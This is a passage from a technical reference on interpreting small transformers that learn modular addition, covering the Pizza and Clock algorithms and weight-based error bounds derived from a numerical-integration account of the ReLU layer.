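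In both released networks, the neurons were most active when a was close to b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer from this that the logits must depend on the separation of a and b, but the weights after the neurons can cancel such a dependence, as the secondary frequencies largely do.

Neurons that receive only the sum of the embeddings should give nearly equal gradients, but Zhong and colleagues measured a gradient similarity of 33.36% in their example with standard attention. Attention may have little effect on the variance of the neurons' inputs but a large effect on their response to small changes. Alternatively, the network may treat its frequencies differently, which the published plot of the inputs would not reveal because it shows only one frequency per network. Measuring both properties for each frequency in the same network would show which explanation is right.

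### The mainline network

The logits of the mainline network rule out a plain Pizza. Suppose that the entire 5% of variance that the formula misses came from a factor that depends on a − b. That factor would have a standard deviation of 23% of its mean, compared with 48% for the Pizza's factor. A corrected Pizza with β = 0.37 has only about 12%, so the logit fit leaves room for it. (These percentages were calculated for this reference.)

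The Fourier transform of the logits is also consistent with attention doing the multiplying, but doesn't prove it. A plain Pizza would add waves in a alone and in b alone at twice each key frequency, each with a third of the amplitude of the main wave. Nanda and colleagues found only the 20 products at the key frequencies. But the correction removes exactly the extra waves, so a corrected Pizza would lack them too.

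Part of the network could plausibly be using a corrected version of the Pizza algorithm. According to Nanda and colleagues' analysis, the attention heads effectively only add the two embeddings at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, which is also the first step of the Pizza algorithm. But the projections at these three frequencies have FVEs between 93% and 97%, well above the 81% that averaging and absolute values would give. Either a second wave corrects the projections, or the neurons remove the dependence on a − b in some other way.

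For these three frequencies, calling one account "multiplication" no longer cleanly distinguishes it from the other, because the output of a Pizza neuron also contains cos u cos v. The remaining testable differences are where the products first appear and how the network removes the dependence on a − b. The four claims do not specify the latter.

A good next step would be to run the test of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues on the mainline network. If the analysis of the heads is right, two principal components should explain almost all the variance in the inputs to neurons tuned to 14, 41 and 42, but noticeably less for 35 and 52. If two components explain almost all the variance at all five frequencies, the multiplying heads contribute little to the neurons, and the Clock would describe the network's output better than it describes the network's mechanism. A validator could then subtract the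 waves at twice the key frequencies from the neurons' inputs. If the network is a corrected Pizza, this should make the logits depend on a − b and lower the FVE of the Clock formula towards 81%.

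## Bounding the network's error from its weights

The checks so far describe what enters and leaves the ReLU layer, but not how its hundreds of neurons together turn the inputs into the outputs. Nanda and colleagues fitted polynomials to the neurons' outputs on all 12,769 pairs, and Zhong and colleagues also ran every pair through a Pizza network to confirm that its neurons double the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* objects that both teams treated the layer as a black box. Because their descriptions of the layer rely on its outputs for every pair, they are no shorter than a complete list of those outputs.

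### Guarantees as a test of an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation that captures how a network works should let someone prove a guarantee about the network's performance with less work than trying every input.

The proof is a program that reads the weights and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A program can do this without any explanation of how the network works, either by always returning zero or by running the network on every input and returning the exact accuracy. An explanation is useful if it allows a high bound to be proved with little computation. The program must also use the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, whereas Nanda and colleagues set the unexplained parts to zero or to their average.

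Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small attention-only transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation was that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
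| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The proof that takes the least computation gives the weakest guarantee, because small unexplained errors add up when each is assumed to take its worst-case value. The guarantee also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. Without one algebraic trick for adding two bounds, the guarantee in the last row falls to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation, even though the explanation is the same.

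*Evaluating Explanations* treats it as established that more faithful explanations give tighter guarantees. Gross and colleagues themselves call their evidence for this suggestive.

### From neurons to an integral

*Modular addition without black-boxes* applies the standard to the ReLU layer of the constant-attention transformer from the previous section. The network has P = 59 and 512 neurons, and it answers all 3,481 pairs correctly. Its key frequencies are 12, 18, 21 and 22. The explanation has four steps.

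For most neurons, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance of the input, and the neuron's weights to the logits almost always have the same main frequency. The neurons therefore fall into four groups by frequency.

**A shared factor.** A neuron at frequency k receives a wave in a and a wave in b, both shifted by the same angle φ, its input phase. Their sum is

cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ) = 2 cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ).

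The first cosine is the same for every neuron in the group. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the cosine's absolute value can be factored out of the ReLU, leaving only its sign inside.

A neuron's weight to candidate c is proportional to cos(w_k c + ψ), where ψ is the neuron's output phase. For the neurons at frequency 12, ψ is almost exactly twice the input phase φ, with an R² above 0.99.

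**A sum that approximates an integral.** The phases are spread around the whole circle. Adding up the neurons of one group therefore approximates

∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The output of a ReLU that receives a cosine contains a weaker wave at twice the frequency. Weighting each neuron by cos(w_k c + 2φ) and adding over all phases cancels everything except that wave, which is why the output phase has to be double the input phase. A negative sign inside the ReLU makes no difference, because it amounts to shifting φ by half a turn and 2φ by a full turn.

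Restoring the shared factor gives |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c)), the Pizza formula. This derivation does not include the weaker secondary waves that later make the logits resemble the Clock's.

### Rectangles under a curve

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the integral. The rectangle's height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights. An example worked out for this reference has a + b = 0, c = 0, and 16 hypothetical neurons with evenly spaced phases and equal widths of π/8.

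| Phase φ | ReLU(cos φ) | cos 2φ | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ±22.5° | 0.924 | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| ±45° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| ±67.5° | 0.383 | −0.707 | −0.271 |
| The other nine | 0 | varies | 0 |

The heights add up to 1.765, and multiplying by π/8 gives an area of 0.693. The exact integral is 2/3, so even 16 neurons approximate it to within 4%. For a candidate a quarter turn away from the correct answer, the positive and negative rectangles cancel, which matches the formula.

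The phases in the trained network are much less regular. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians, and a standard deviation of 0.049. The mean implies about 116 neurons. Phases scattered at random would have gaps that vary about as much, although *Modular addition without black-boxes* describes the phases as roughly uniform.

According to a calculation made for this reference, 116 random phases with equal widths would typically give an error of about a third of the integral's average size. The trained network's error is only about 5%. Training must therefore have balanced the phases and widths against each other, but how it did so isn't part of the explanation.

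### The error bound

The proof uses only half of the ReLU. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 and the x/2 part integrates to zero, the curve to bound is

h(φ) = |cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ)| · cos(w_k c + 2φ).

The slope of this curve never exceeds 2 for any a, b and c, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these differences across the rectangle's width gives the largest error the neuron can cause, and summing those errors over the neurons gives a bound for the whole group. A second term, the sum of each width times |ψ − 2φ|, accounts for phases ψ that are not exactly 2φ.

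Neither term contains a, b or c, so a single pass over the neurons covers every pair and every candidate. The bound can therefore be computed in time linear in the number of parameters, although reading the phases off the weights takes extra work. By comparison, running all pairs through just the first matrix of the layer would take about 228 million multiplications (calculated for this reference). *Modular addition without black-boxes* leaves a linear-time description of the whole network to future research.

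The curve also repeats every half turn, so the proof can overlay the two halves of the circle, which makes the rectangles narrower and the bound tighter. The table gives the results as fractions of the integral's average size.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running all inputs | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Guaranteed bound, from the weights | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

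A bound of 100% would be worthless, because approximating the layer's output as zero also gives an error of 100%. All four bounds are below 100%, but they are roughly 11 to 16 times the actual errors. Most of the excess comes from phases that lie outside their own rectangles. If 116 neurons had perfectly even phases, equal widths and exact doubling, the same method would give a bound of about 10%.

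A tighter bound seems possible at a similar cost. The absolute value of a cosine is itself a sum of waves whose weights shrink quickly, so the error depends on a series of sums such as Σ width · cos(2mφ), for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each sum takes one pass over the neurons. Computing the first 21 and assuming the worst about the rest would leave about 12% unaccounted for, to which a validator would have to add the measured sums and the imperfect doubling. (Both this estimate and the one for even phases were calculated for this reference.)

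Anyone repeating the calculation should check the code as well as the paper. In the printed formula for the error of one rectangle, the expressions for a phase inside its rectangle and a phase outside it are swapped. If the code had the same mistake, it would understate the error of every rectangle that contains its own phase, so the result would not be a guaranteed bound. An appendix also swaps the integrals for the two halves of the ReLU.

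### The other 150 networks

*Modular addition without black-boxes* repeats the analysis on 150 more networks with different random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron has the same main frequency at its input and output. In another 27, these frequencies differ for fewer than ten neurons. The paper calculates the bounds only for the 100 networks where every neuron's frequencies match.

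In 78 of them, the doubling of phases holds with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. In 54, the mean gap between phases is larger than the standard deviation of the gaps, which the paper takes as a sign that the phases are roughly uniform. This criterion is weak, since random phases would meet it slightly more than half the time at any one frequency (calculated for this reference).

The 100 networks have 358 groups of neurons, one for each key frequency. In 295 of these groups (82%), all the actual errors are below 0.1, compared with an average size of 0.85 for the integral. The median bound for these groups is 0.40, or 47% of that average size, and 99% of the bounds are below 0.85.

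The paper concludes that its method gives a useful bound whenever a network performs numerical integration. But identifying those 295 groups required the actual errors, which come from running the networks on every input, and a third of the networks had already been excluded. The results support the integral account for most but not all networks of this kind.

### What a wrong explanation would produce

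A wrong account of the layer should yield no useful bound. If the output phases were unrelated to the input phases, they would differ from 2φ by a quarter of a turn on average, and the second term alone would be more than 11 times the integral's average size (calculated for this reference). For a lookup network, the bound could not even be calculated, because a neuron that responds to a single pair has no main wave and therefore no phase to enter into the formula.

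The test has also distinguished between rival explanations of real networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine permutations of five objects. For this task, Stander and colleagues had proposed that neurons sort permutations into classes. Wu and colleagues proposed instead that the neurons' weights come from a small set of vectors that the permutations rearrange.

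To test an explanation of the trained network, the program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The program counts an input pair as correct only if the right answer's lead in the idealised network exceeds the largest possible difference between the idealised and trained networks' logits.

The account based on classes gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The new account gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, with most results near 0% or 100%. Computing the new guarantee took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. In many of the networks with poor guarantees, Wu and colleagues found specific departures from their account. The guarantee averaged 91.7% among the 55% of networks without such departures.

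The interventions of Stander and colleagues gave results in the same direction as before when repeated on a network that could not be using the proposed classes. They would therefore have supported an explanation known to be wrong for that network.

A good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero doesn't refute one, because the proof may be clumsy or the explanation incomplete. Wu and colleagues point out that the account based on classes contains correct observations, and that their program may have assumed the worst case more often than necessary.

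### What the bounds leave open

The bounds for modular addition apply to part of the ReLU layer's output, one frequency at a time, and don't guarantee any answers. If each candidate's score could be wrong by the full amount, the four bounds together could not certify the answer to a single pair, however the network weighted its frequencies. The actual errors are far smaller and would leave the correct answer well ahead, at least when a = b and the weights are equal. (Both results were calculated for this reference.)

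The bounds also omit the x/2 half of the ReLU, the skip connections and the neurons' biases. The x/2 half matters because it carries the secondary waves that correct the Pizza's weakness. When *Modular addition without black-boxes* bounds the whole ReLU, the bound for frequency 12 rises to about 130% of the integral's average size, so that bound is useless. The bounds for the other three frequencies are between about 80% and 95%.

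Bounds this loose can't rule out every other description of the layer's output. In the simplest version of the Pizza algorithm, four neurons a quarter of a turn apart compute |x| − |y|, where x and y are the coordinates of the midpoint. With suitable scaling, this differs from the exact cosine by at most 28% of its average size (calculated for this reference), well within all four bounds. The phases in the weights do rule out this version, because they are spread around the whole circle instead of sitting at four points.

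### Proofs for wide networks and trained attention

Other authors have proved that idealised networks of this type add correctly if they are wide enough. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* proves this for networks built from cosines or square waves, in the limit of infinitely many neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* uses the same kind of integral for a network that gives a and b separate random phases. In that network, the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, or twice the input phase when the two are equal.

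Such proofs show that the method can work, but they establish little about trained networks of ordinary size. The proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* includes an explicit upper bound on the probability of a wrong answer. According to a calculation for this reference, with P = 113 this bound falls below 100% only for networks with at least about nine billion neurons, while the networks in the paper's experiments have 2,000.

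None of these results covers the 2023 mainline network, whose trained attention adds products of waves to the neurons' inputs. Those inputs are no longer simply the product of a factor that depends on a − b and a wave in a + b, so the shared factor can't be taken out of the ReLU.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no error bound for networks with trained attention. The closest result comes from Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who recorded the input pair (a, b) that activates each neuron most strongly in hundreds of networks with P = 59. With both constant and trained attention, these pairs cluster around a = b, as they should if a neuron's two waves have the same phase. But inferring phases from these pairs assumes that each neuron receives one wave in a and one in b, and the researchers don't bound the error of that assumption.

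In the mainline network, the integral is most likely to give a useful bound at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, where the heads appear only to add the embeddings. A validator could test whether the output phases at these frequencies are double the input phases, then calculate the bound with an extra term for the largest product that attention could contribute. At frequencies 35 and 52, where attention multiplies, that term would probably be too large for the bound to be useful.
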